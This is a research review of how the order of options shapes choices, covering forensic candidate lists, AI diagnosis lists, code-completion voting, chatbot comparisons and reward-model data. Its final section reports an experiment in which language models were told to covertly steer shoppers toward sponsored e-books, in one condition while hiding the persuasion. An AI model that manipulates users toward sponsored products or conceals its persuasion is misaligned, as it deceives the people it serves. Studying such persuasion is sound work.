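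Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether order affects these conclusions. They gave 23 working examiners 3,680 candidate lists, an average of 160 each, as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers moved to first place, near the top, near the bottom or last place, as Dror and Wertheim (2011) explain in an earlier report on the work, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

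The position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive. Position mattered most when they made the comparison quickly. Examiners also made more false identifications near the top of the list, some of them even though the true match was further down. The matching print's similarity score had no effect, so examiners seem to have responded to the order rather than the scores.

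In a study of search pages, someone who doesn't click a result may never have seen it, but these examiners recorded wrong conclusions about the matching print, so overlooking it cannot explain all their misses. They may have looked at it too briefly. According to Stewart and Kukucka's (2025) account of the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, a study of 121 examiners, found that missed identifications were associated with shorter comparison times. But an examiner who already doubts a low-ranked print will probably move on sooner, so a short comparison could result from trust bias as well as haste.

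The finding about missed matches is stronger evidence of a position effect than the finding about false identifications, which is harder to interpret. If the wrong prints stayed in the system's order, those near the top were also the most similar to the crime-scene print, and similarity alone could have caused more errors there. Stewart and Kukucka describe the results as shuffled, which would remove this problem, but Dror and colleagues' summary mentions moving only the matching print. False identifications are also rare. Gibb and Riemen cite an FBI study that found a rate of 0.1%, compared with 7.5% for missed matches.

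### Face-recognition candidates

Face-recognition systems also produce lists of candidates for people to check. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Trained passport officers did no better than students. These error rates show that the task is difficult, but they are not evidence that the order of the candidates caused the errors.

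A machine may still influence people's answers more when the task is difficult. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged whether two faces matched after learning what an algorithm had decided. The algorithm's decision influenced them more when a mask covered part of the face, yet they remained just as confident in their answers. Although the algorithm judged a single pair rather than ranking a list, the result resembles those from search pages, where rank seemed to matter most when the snippets revealed little.

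Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the American public a suspect's face and three candidate faces in random order. The first candidate always had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. None of the three was the suspect.

| Candidate's place and score | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| First, 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
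| Second, 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Third, 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the first face about one point more similar to the suspect than the third, although the first face was chosen at random. The highest score was always in first place, so this difference could equally come from the scores, from position, or from both. Stewart and Kukucka attribute it to the scores.

The 110 people who identified someone chose the three candidates about equally often. The sample is small enough that each candidate's share has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a moderate effect is still possible. Many participants may also have paid little attention to the scores, since only 14% made at most one error on a six-item check of what they had seen.

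In a second task with different faces, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned a biographical detail to each candidate. The candidate with a record of similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, compared with 26% and 23% for the other two. Biographical details may therefore matter more than a score, although the two tasks also differed in the race of the people shown.

### Ranked diagnoses

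Experiments with doctors seldom, if ever, vary the order of an AI system's suggestions. A more common design, used in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, compares doctors who see an AI's ten suggested diagnoses with doctors who see none. This tests whether the list as a whole helps. In a survey of Italian physicians, *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, respondents agreed most with the diagnosis that ChatGPT had listed first, but that diagnosis was also correct, so they may have recognised the right answer.

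*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of the top candidate. One group of physicians saw a list of suggested diagnoses that included the most likely one, while another saw a list without it. The second group changed their initial diagnosis more often. The researchers suggest that doctors may become less open to alternatives when a list confirms what they already think. That is plausible, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and removing a diagnosis changes the list's content as well as its order.

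The physicians' initial certainty predicted what they did more consistently. Those who were surer of their first diagnosis asked for less information and changed their minds less often. A fair test of order would show doctors the same diagnoses in different orders and record how sure they were beforehand, because a list may have little influence on someone who has already decided.

### How much information rank carries

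Shuffling a candidate list could make examiners divide their attention more equally among the prints, but it discards useful information. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022), in *Next Generation Identification system*, report the FBI's tests of its fingerprint search. The gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best sign that the first was the true match. When the gap was at least 1,200 points, the first candidate was the match in 99.3% of trials. FBI examiners now compare fewer candidates per search because the search has become more accurate.

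The ranking is less reliable when no candidate stands out, and older systems were weaker overall. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) describes a 2010 government test in which the best system ranked the true match first for only 66.7% of 1,114 crime-scene prints. That figure covers every search in the test, while the FBI's covers only searches with a clear leader, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the systems have improved.

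Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95% of matches are ranked first, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. An examiner who looked only at the first candidate would then miss 50 of every 1,000 matches. Trusting the rank can be sensible, but here a missed match may leave a serious offender free.

Shuffling the list would make examiners compare more prints. Suppose every list has 15 candidates, and the match is first in 95% of lists and equally likely to be in any other place in the rest. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match makes about 1.4 comparisons on average. If the system shuffles the list, the average rises to eight. The examiner then sees an average of seven wrong prints before the right one, instead of fewer than one, and might falsely identify any of them as the match.

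If the match isn't in the database, the examiner has to compare all 15 candidates whether the list is ranked or shuffled, so shuffling adds no work. The risk in these searches is that AFIS will put a print first even when every candidate is wrong, because, as AAAS notes, it looks for similar prints and does not determine whether the same finger made them. Gibb and Riemen point out that larger databases are more likely to contain a very close lookalike.

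### Shuffled lists, hidden scores and judging first

Stewart and Kukucka's most cautious proposal for face recognition is to hide the scores and show the candidates in random order. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police are considering the same change for fingerprints, and say it needs more research, including on how it would affect examiners' work. Dror and Wertheim's results suggest that hiding only the scores would achieve little for fingerprints, because examiners responded to the order and not to the scores.

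A laboratory could keep some of the ranking's benefit by using the scores to decide how many candidates an examiner compares, then shuffling them. A search with a large gap in scores might produce a short list, and an unclear search a long one. But examiners would soon learn that a list with one candidate meant the system was confident. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding the faces of people known to be innocent, such as those who died before the crime. This would disguise the system's confidence and reveal how often reviewers pick someone who cannot be guilty. It would also lengthen the list, and they cite evidence that people identify faces less accurately from longer lists.

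Another approach, suggested by Stewart and Kukucka, is to reveal the machine's scores only after reviewers have recorded a decision, and to keep a record of any changes they then make. This would not always prevent bias, but it would show when the scores had changed someone's mind.

Dutch examiners already analyse the crime-scene print before they see a candidate. One reason is the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review quoted by AAAS found that, after noticing up to ten points of unusual similarity, FBI examiners began to see features in the crime-scene print that were really in Mayfield's.

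When a Dutch examiner reports a match, two others examine the print independently, without knowing the earlier conclusions, which can catch a false identification. If the examiner finds no match, the police mark the print's features again and repeat the search. This gives an overlooked match another chance to be noticed, possibly at a higher rank. These safeguards take a lot of labour. A case that goes to a full review after examiners disagree can involve eight people, and investigators often decide that this last stage is unnecessary.

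*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports a study in which eye specialists diagnosed 100 cases, then saw the response of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, and could revise their own ranked lists. Before they saw the response, their first choice was correct 83.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for AMIE's. Seeing it helped them even though they had already committed to their own answers. They ranked the correct diagnosis significantly higher afterwards, and agreement between them on the first choice rose from 66% to 77%. But no group saw AMIE's response first, so the study does not show that specialists do better when they make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

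The increase in agreement is also weaker evidence than the improvement in ranking. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) caution in *Bias in the Loop* that reviewers who have all seen the same machine suggestions may share the machine's mistakes, so their agreement can overstate quality.

Experts who form a judgment before seeing the AI's list get an independent check only if they keep that judgment out of the AI's input. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), expert input moved the correct diagnosis up the list, on average, in 20 of 21 language models. Deliberately misleading input moved it down in 17 and made all 21 less likely to include it in their top three. A doctor who tells the AI what they suspect may therefore find their own idea at the top of its list and mistake it for a second opinion.

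The amount of work it takes to reject a suggestion also matters. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong figures. These workers were not experts and saw one suggestion at a time, but a laboratory that required a written reason only for rejecting the top candidate could create the same incentive to accept it.

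## Choosing between several completions from a language model

In an experiment with more than 1,600 software developers, 86% of choices went to the top one of two AI suggestions, even though developers, unlike fingerprint examiners, can quickly check what an AI system suggests. In another experiment, people talked with four language models side by side, and a model's place on the screen hardly affected how they ranked it. Both experiments put the outputs in random order.

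### Two suggestions in a code editor

A completion is a piece of text or code that a language model produces in reply to a prompt. Coding assistants usually show one completion at a time, as a preview inside the file, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that showed two completions from different models, one above the other. Developers pressed Tab to accept the top one, pressed Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or kept typing to ignore both. Each acceptance counted as a vote for the model that wrote the code. The extension waited until both completions were ready before showing them, so the faster model's completion did not appear first.

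In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Without a position effect, the top completion would have won about half of the votes, but it won 86%. Moving a completion from the bottom to the top therefore raised its average chance of winning from 14% to 86%, or by 72 percentage points. This means at least 72% of the votes depended on position, provided that the order didn't affect whether people voted.

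Arena, which ranks language models by public vote, published earlier figures from the same project, based on about 10,000 comparisons among nine models. The completion shown at the top won 82% of those votes. Results for two of the models show how position and content together affected the votes.

| | Chosen when on top | Chosen when below | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 63.3 points |
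| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% | 72.2 points |
| Content effect | 1.7 points | 10.6 points | |

Each model faced a mix of opponents, so the content effect here is the change from replacing Flash with Sonnet against the usual opponents. Even the smaller position effect is about six times the larger content effect. But both models were among the best available at the time and may often have written similar code, which would keep the content effect small.

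Oddly, content mattered much more in the lower place. Because every vote has one winner, these figures also show that developers passed over the top completion in 13.3% of votes when it came from Sonnet and 15.0% when it came from Flash. But they chose the lower completion nearly twice as often when it came from Sonnet instead of Flash. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the models, each percentage comes from about 1,100 votes and has a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Arena had not found the reason when it published the figures. Perhaps developers took the top completion by default and switched only when something in the lower one caught their attention.

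### Four conversations side by side

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four language models. One was a standard Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a description of the user in its instructions. The researchers had trained the other two further on people's ratings of earlier conversations, and one of these adapted to the individual user.

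Each participant typed an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models, and picked a favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes in a four-panel window. The researchers instructed them to talk to each model enough to form an opinion. Afterwards, participants ranked the models from best to worst. They repeated the procedure for four kinds of topic. Each time, the researchers randomised the models' positions and identified the models only by letters.

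If position had made no difference, each position would have received 25% of the top rankings. Position A received 24.1%, B 23.2%, C 24.1% and D 28.6%. Only D's advantage was statistically significant. A model's odds of being ranked best were 1.19 times as high in position D as in position A (confidence interval 1.05 to 1.34).

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who read from left to right may pay slightly more attention to the right of a screen. Recency is another possible explanation. Someone who works through the panels from A to D ranks the models soon after talking to D, when that conversation is freshest in memory, much as the last words on a list were for Murdock's students.

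Choosing between these explanations requires knowing the order in which people talked to the models. The study recorded which model each person replied to first after the opening round, but the published results group these choices by model, not by position. The odds of getting the first reply were 14% higher for the individually adapted model than for the standard one, a barely statistically significant difference. The other two models did not differ clearly from the standard one. Something in the opening replies may therefore have influenced which model people replied to first, but these results can't show whether people also tended to start on the left.

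### Simulated raters with a different bias

Researchers often use language models to simulate users because this costs far less than recruiting people. Kirk and colleagues tested the practice by having OpenAI's GPT-4o stand in for each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the four conversations the participant had held and ranked them. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the four models.

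The table shows the odds that a model came out best in each place, relative to the first place.

| Model's place | People | GPT-4o, reading people's conversations | GPT-4o, after its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 1.19 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

After its own conversations, GPT-4o chose the model in the first position as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model in the last position in 7.2%. When it read people's conversations instead, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. Its ranking instructions were not to let the order influence its choice.

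People saw four panels at once, while GPT-4o received the conversations one after another in a single long text. Kirk and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's bias toward the first position to this difference. A company that tested the four-panel layout only on simulated users would have found a strong advantage for the first position, although real people weakly preferred the last.

### Both studies on one scale

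Percentages from a choice between two completions and a choice between four models are hard to compare directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which many AI leaderboards use, provides a common scale. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and predicts the result of any match from the two strengths. If *β*ᵢ is the strength of model *i* and *β*ⱼ the strength of model *j*:

chance that *i* beats *j* = exp(*β*ᵢ) / [exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ)]

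The log-odds of a win, ln(chance of winning / chance of losing), then equals the difference in strength:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a model that is stronger by 1 has a 73% chance. These differences add up, so if A is 0.3 stronger than B, and B is 0.2 stronger than C, then A is 0.5 stronger than C and should beat it 62% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

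The basic model ignores where each output appeared. To include place, we add a number *γ* for the advantage of being on top:

log-odds that the top completion wins = *γ* + *β* of the top model − *β* of the bottom model

When the two models are equally strong, only *γ* affects which completion is more likely to win. If the top completion gets 86% of votes, *γ* = ln(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8. A model in the lower position would therefore need a strength score about 1.8 higher than its rival's to have an even chance of winning. Without a position effect, that advantage would win it 86% of votes.

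The formula extends to four options, where the chance that someone ranks a model best is proportional to exp(*β* + the advantage of its position). In the conversation study, the advantage of the last position over the first was ln(1.19), or about 0.17.

| | Developers' completions | Side-by-side conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the favoured place, in log-odds | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| Resulting split between two equally good outputs | 86% to 14% | 54% to 46% |
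| Difference between the strongest and weakest models | about 0.45 | 0.75 |

By this measure, position mattered about four times as much as content for the developers, and the ratio was roughly reversed in the conversations. The comparison depends on which models each study included, and the two groups were doing quite different tasks. But the difference between 1.8 and 0.17 is too large for the choice of models to explain.

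The figure of 0.45 is larger than the 0.22 difference between the strengths that Chi and colleagues published, 0.07 for DeepSeek Coder and −0.15 for GPT-4o mini, because they fitted the basic model without *γ*, which compresses the differences. Suppose one model is 0.45 stronger than another. With *γ* at 1.8, it wins 91% of votes when its completion is on top and 20% when it is on the bottom, an average of about 55%. An analysis that ignores position uses only this average, which implies a difference in strength of about 0.22.

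Using a single *γ* for all pairs is an approximation. It is about 1.5 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Flash when calculated for each from the early figures. Using a single strength per model is also an approximation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The stronger of two closely related models won more often than their strengths implied. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. If the effect of content varies with how alike two answers are, the effect of position may well vary too.

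### Why developers took the top completion

Accepting the top completion takes one key, Tab, while accepting the bottom one takes two. Chi and colleagues checked whether developers were pressing Tab by reflex. Developers took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, which is too long for most votes to have been reflexive. But the extra key could still have tipped close decisions, and people may have spent the 6 seconds reading only the top completion.

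Another measurement by Chi and colleagues suggests that many developers chose the top completion without comparing it with the other. They scored how alike the two completions were, based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They left out comments and pairs that were identical or very different. Developers who chose the lower completion took longer when the two were more alike, as you would expect if they were comparing them. Similarity did not slow developers who chose the top one, though it should have if they had usually compared the two first.

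The most likely explanation is satisficing, meaning that users read the top completion, found it good enough and accepted it. Chi and colleagues infer from the overall median of 7 seconds that users considered both completions, but the pattern with similar pairs makes this doubtful for many of the cases where users chose the top one.

Habit probably contributed to the top completion's advantage. The extension closely resembled ordinary coding assistants, in which Tab accepts the only suggestion, so developers who had used one already knew a quick way to accept the top completion. An experiment could separate the effect of the key from the effect of position by giving half the users Tab for the lower completion. Ease or habit would be the main cause if the advantage moved with the key, and reading order would be the main cause if it stayed with the top completion.

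The setting also encouraged quick decisions. The extension began preparing suggestions when typing paused for half a second, whether or not the developer wanted help. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and even counted in pairs, only about one pair in 190 led to a vote. In *Grounded Copilot* (2023), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers use a coding assistant and distinguished two ways of working. In "acceleration", programmers know what to write next and want to write it faster. In "exploration", they are unsure how to proceed and use the assistant to see their options. Someone who already has the next line in mind only needs to check whether the top completion matches it, and has little reason to read another.

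In that situation, taking the top completion may be sensible. When the order is random, a developer who always takes the top completion gets the worse one half the time. Suppose that reading the lower one as well takes 3 seconds, the difference between the two median times. Comparing them then saves time on average only if a worse choice takes more than 6 seconds to fix. The 3-second figure is rough because the two medians come from different decisions, but two strong models will often write code that differs by less than 6 seconds' work.

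To find out whether the habit does any harm, researchers would need to track what happens to accepted code, since developers can later edit or delete it. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how much of it persists. If developers deleted or rewrote top completions more often than bottom ones, that would be a sign that they were accepting the top ones too readily.

### Ties and instructions to read everything

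The extension had no button for a tie. A developer who wanted the code but thought both completions equally good had to accept one of them, and the top one was easier to accept. Chatbot Arena does allow ties, and Bakshi and colleagues report that people declared one in 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model.

Suppose that a share *t* of all votes were really ties and went to the top completion, while the rest split evenly. The top completion would then win *t* + (1 − *t*)/2 of the votes. With *t* at 44%, that is 72%, well short of 86%. Ties would have to make up 72% of all votes for the top completion to reach 86%. Short pieces of code may be more alike than chat answers, so hidden ties could explain a good part of the position effect, but probably not all of it.

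Judgements by paid raters provide another check. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of human judgements for training language models. For each task, three to five raters read a prompt and two responses, scored each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good.

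After the researchers averaged the raters' answers, Response 2 was ahead in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no clear winner in the rest. The later response's advantage was about 0.13 in log-odds. Most of this advantage came from tasks in which the raters thought one response was only slightly better, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%.

Even this small difference may not be a position effect. The raters' separate helpfulness scores also favoured Response 2, which was ahead in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured whatever they read last. The helpfulness scores can't show which explanation is right, because the same raters gave them with both responses in front of them. Showing some of the pairs in reverse order would have distinguished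 the two explanations.

Whatever the cause, a lack of ties did not produce anything like the developers' preference for the top. The paid raters had to score both responses before choosing, and the participants in the conversation study had to talk to all four models. In both studies, position made little difference, with a slight advantage for the last item. This fits the Waterloo eye-tracking study, in which position mattered little once people had looked properly at the useful result. If people have to examine every item, most of the advantage of being first should disappear, though a slight advantage for the last item may remain.

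It is still an inference from studies that differ in many other ways. The developers chose between stacked pieces of code in seconds, in the middle of their own work, while the others were paid to compare conversations or written answers. Arena also tested a code-editing tool that falls somewhere between these cases. Developers highlighted code and described the change they wanted, then waited for the tool to show two suggestions side by side in random order. The share of votes for each side would therefore be useful evidence, but Arena's report on the first 3,000 votes gives only the ratings of the six models.

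### What random order repairs in a leaderboard

Random order keeps a leaderboard from rewarding a model for its position. Each model appears on top about half the time, so any advantage from position largely cancels out. In the early figures, Sonnet won 55% of its votes and Flash won 49%, averaged over the two positions. These averages can be compared fairly, although neither model's results from a single position could have been.

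The balance is only approximate. A model with 2,000 votes might by luck appear on top 52% of the time. With a position effect of 72 points, that would raise its win rate by about 1.4 points, when the strongest model beats the weakest only about 55% of the time. Alternating the positions so that each model is on top exactly half the time would avoid this error.

Randomizing the order also can't restore the information lost when position decides votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one vote about the difference between two models is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the top completion wins. If the models are equally strong and there is no position effect, *p* is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. If a position effect raises *p* to 0.86, the information falls to 0.12, because position alone makes each vote fairly predictable. A leaderboard would then need about twice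 as many votes to measure the same difference equally well.

That assumes the analysis includes *γ*. An analysis that ignores position and relies on random order alone needs about four times as many votes as it would without a position effect. The position effect roughly halves how much a given difference in strength changes the average win rate but leaves the random variation in that average unchanged, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as much data. With a position effect as small as the one in the conversation study, the analysis would need less than 1% more votes.

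Chi and colleagues recorded which model's completion was on top, so they could easily have added the position term *γ*. They did fit a version that accounted for completion length and model speed, and the main groups of models hardly changed. Adding position probably wouldn't change the ranking much either, but it would spread the models further apart relative to the margin of error.

As a simulated rater, GPT-4o was strongly biased towards the first position, yet its rankings, combined over all the trials, gave estimates of the four models' strengths that correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.98 to 0.99. Its individual judgements were much less accurate. It picked the person's favourite model only 32% of the time after its own conversations and 40% after reading the person's, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions based on people's own separate ratings were right 69% of the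 time. Position was not the only reason for GPT-4o's mistakes, but randomising the order could remove its effect only from the averages, not from any single judgement.

### Order in training data

AI companies also use such votes to train reward models, which learn to give higher scores to the answers people chose. The companies then train chatbots to produce answers that score well. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each chatbot.

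If one chatbot's answers always appeared in the favoured place, a reward model could learn to reward that chatbot's style. Random order prevents this, but many votes still depend on position rather than quality. Suppose 80% of people who read both answers would prefer answer A, but 72% of votes go to whichever answer is on top, regardless of quality. With random order, A gets half of those votes and 80% of the remaining 28%, or about 58% of the total. The reward model would still learn that A is better, but it would greatly underestimate how strongly readers prefer it.

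Reward models that process both answers together can also learn to favour one position. When Wang and colleagues trained such a model, they added a copy of each pair with the order reversed and the label changed to match. This stops the model from learning that Response 2 tends to win, but it doesn't correct the human judgements. If a rater chose an answer only because it came last, both copies record that answer as better.

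Showing people the same pair of answers in both orders would reveal votes that depend on position. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this test on language-model judges, and on people with a sample of 750 pairs, in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They counted a choice as biased if the rater picked the first answer both times or the last answer both times. But someone choosing at random would pick the first answer twice in 25% of cases and the last answer twice in another 25%, so the raw count mixes position effects with guessing.

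Showing people the same two completions twice, with the order swapped the second time, can separate a position effect from random choice. The position effect is the share of cases where they pick the top completion both times minus the share where they pick the bottom one both times. For someone choosing at random, each share is 25%, so the difference is zero. If people choosing between two equally good completions took the top one 86% of the time, they would pick the top one twice in 74% of cases and the bottom one twice in 2%, a position effect of 72 points. They would stick with the same completion in only 24% of cases, so a company that kept only consistent votes would have to discard about three quarters of them.

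Logs from ordinary products have the same problem as click logs, because the system usually puts its highest-rated answer on top. If developers accept the top completion 86% of the time when the two are equally good, the system's first choice will seem right 86% of the time even when its ranking is worthless. Training on the developers' choices will then reinforce the system's existing ranking, unless the company sometimes swaps the order at random.

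The loss of information matters most when adapting a model to one person, because one person casts few votes to average over. The developers in the code-completion study cast about seven votes each. If position decided 72% of them, only about two votes per person reflected which code that person preferred.

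## Recommendations in a chat: place against wording

In the experiment with coding suggestions, researchers could swap two completions without changing a word of either. But a chatbot that recommends products usually puts all its suggestions in one reply, and the same language model decides which products to name, in what order, and how to describe each one. Someone who takes the first suggestion may be responding to its position, its description, or both.

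### What a ranked list assumes

Suppose someone with a cat and a small flat asks a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy. This is an invented reply:

> For a small flat I'd go with the Alder. It is quiet enough to use in the evening, it fits in a cupboard, and its brush picks up cat hair well. The Birch is cheaper but louder. The Cedar is another option.

The Alder comes first, gets 31 of the 45 words and is the only machine the reply endorses. If most readers buy the Alder, their purchases can't show how much its place influenced their choice. Research on search pages can separate the effect of place from that of wording because a ranked list has certain properties, most of which this reply lacks.

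On a search page, researchers can move one result without editing the others. In the chat answer, the sentence about the Birch compares it with the Alder, so if that sentence came first, readers wouldn't yet have heard of the Alder. A researcher would have to rewrite the sentence, which would change the wording as well as the order.

The set of options also varies, and the model may leave some products out entirely. According to ProMarket, shop searches tend to favour best sellers, while conversational AI shifts attention towards established brands, which often cost more. In the research it describes, people shopping with AI reported less trust than those using ordinary search, yet they spent more.

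People can read a search result's snippet with little effort before deciding whether to open the page. In the reply about vacuum cleaners, the description is nearly all the reader has to go on, and they have to leave the chat to check whether the Alder really is quiet.

A chatbot's logs may not record what people do after they leave. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a chatbot recommended a brand to people with no recent recorded contact with it, 7.2% searched Google for the brand within a week, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the conversation. Links inside the answers accounted for a tiny share of later visits to brands and shops, so a record of clicks would have missed most of the response. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company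 that produces such analyses for customers, and they don't publish the size of the panel.

A search engine can change a web page's rank without changing its wording, but a chat model controls both the order of its recommendations and how strongly it words them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of answers that named one, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for Google's AI Overviews. These figures include labels anywhere in an answer, so they don't show that the first product named is usually the one called best. Many answers, including 71% of ChatGPT's, also grouped products by category, so a product could be first in its group but halfway down the answer.

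People can skip ahead in a written reply, especially if product names stand out, but they can't easily do so when a voice assistant reads the options aloud. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on conversational search, cites work in which simply turning text results into audio made the experience worse and required more mental effort. Order could therefore matter more in speech, although the memory experiments suggest that listeners may favour the last option as well as the first.

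Follow-up questions can undo the order. If the user asks which vacuum cleaner is cheapest, the Birch moves to the top of the next reply. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (2011) describes this as an advantage over ranked lists, because the user's answers narrow the options and can reorder them. The audit found that chatbots often invite such answers, with clarifying questions in 82% of ChatGPT's responses and more than 90% of those from the other two systems. But if the user asks to hear more about the Alder, which was already ahead, the next reply will add to the words spent on it.

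### Five ways to promote an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested promotion by place and by wording in the same shopping task. Each of 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it after the study. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored, so people would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time if promotion had no effect.

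Each of the five conditions had about 400 participants. One group used a search page that showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five leading language models, which answered each request with a carousel of five book cards, always with the sponsored book first.

In one chat condition, the cards showed the books' original catalogue descriptions. In the other three, the model wrote new descriptions of all five books, under instructions to steer people towards the sponsored one. One of these three conditions also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label on them. In another, the model's instructions included hiding what it was doing.

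| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, first and persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chat, first and persuasion, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
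| Chat, first and concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

First place alone had a modest effect in the chat. Books in first place got 26.8% of choices, while those in the other four places averaged 18.3% each. The advantage was about 0.38 in log-odds, larger than the 0.17 for the last of four side-by-side conversations but much smaller than the 1.8 for the top coding suggestion. In the search condition, the share choosing a sponsored book was not clearly different from 20%. The gap between chat and search was not statistically significant either, but Salvi and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a difference of four or five points.

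Persuasion added another 34.4 points. Since the sponsored book came first in all the chat conditions, this increase came from the wording. It isn't a content effect in the sense used for search results, because the model changed what people read about the books, not the books themselves.

When openly persuading, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also praised it far more often, while caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common in descriptions of the other books. In a statistical analysis of the conversations, these warnings about the other books predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise. However, the models chose their tactics as each conversation developed, so the analysis can't prove which tactics changed people's minds.

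Concealing the persuasion made it weaker but harder to notice. The models were told to write descriptions of similar length, but descriptions of sponsored books still averaged 29 words longer. People chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time, well above the 26.8% for first place alone.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and label, a difference that is not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such disclosure is not enough to protect users. That seems right, since more than half still chose a sponsored book. The label may still have helped, as the margin of error runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The labelled and concealed conditions also ran two weeks after the others, which makes comparisons between the two rounds slightly less reliable.

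Salvi and colleagues measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. In the main persuasion condition, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but they identified the favoured books with 80.1% accuracy. When the system promoted books only by place, the few who reported bias did little better than guessing. Persuasive descriptions are easier to notice than placement because a neutrally described book at the front of a carousel looks like any other.

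Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, and could choose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Before the reveal, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Afterward, the share in the main persuasion condition fell by 5.2 points from about 38%, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book.

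Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign that the models had created real conviction. But in every condition, more than 60% of people gave up a book for a dollar, though the average catalogue price was $7.40. Much of the persuasion may have decided choices between books that people didn't care much about.

### Persuasion without first place

The experiment tested three of the four combinations of position and wording. It did not test persuasive wording from the model for a book further along the carousel, so the 61.2% combines the effects of first place and persuasive wording.

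| | First place | Other places, average |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue description | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| Description promoting the book | 61.2% | Not tested |

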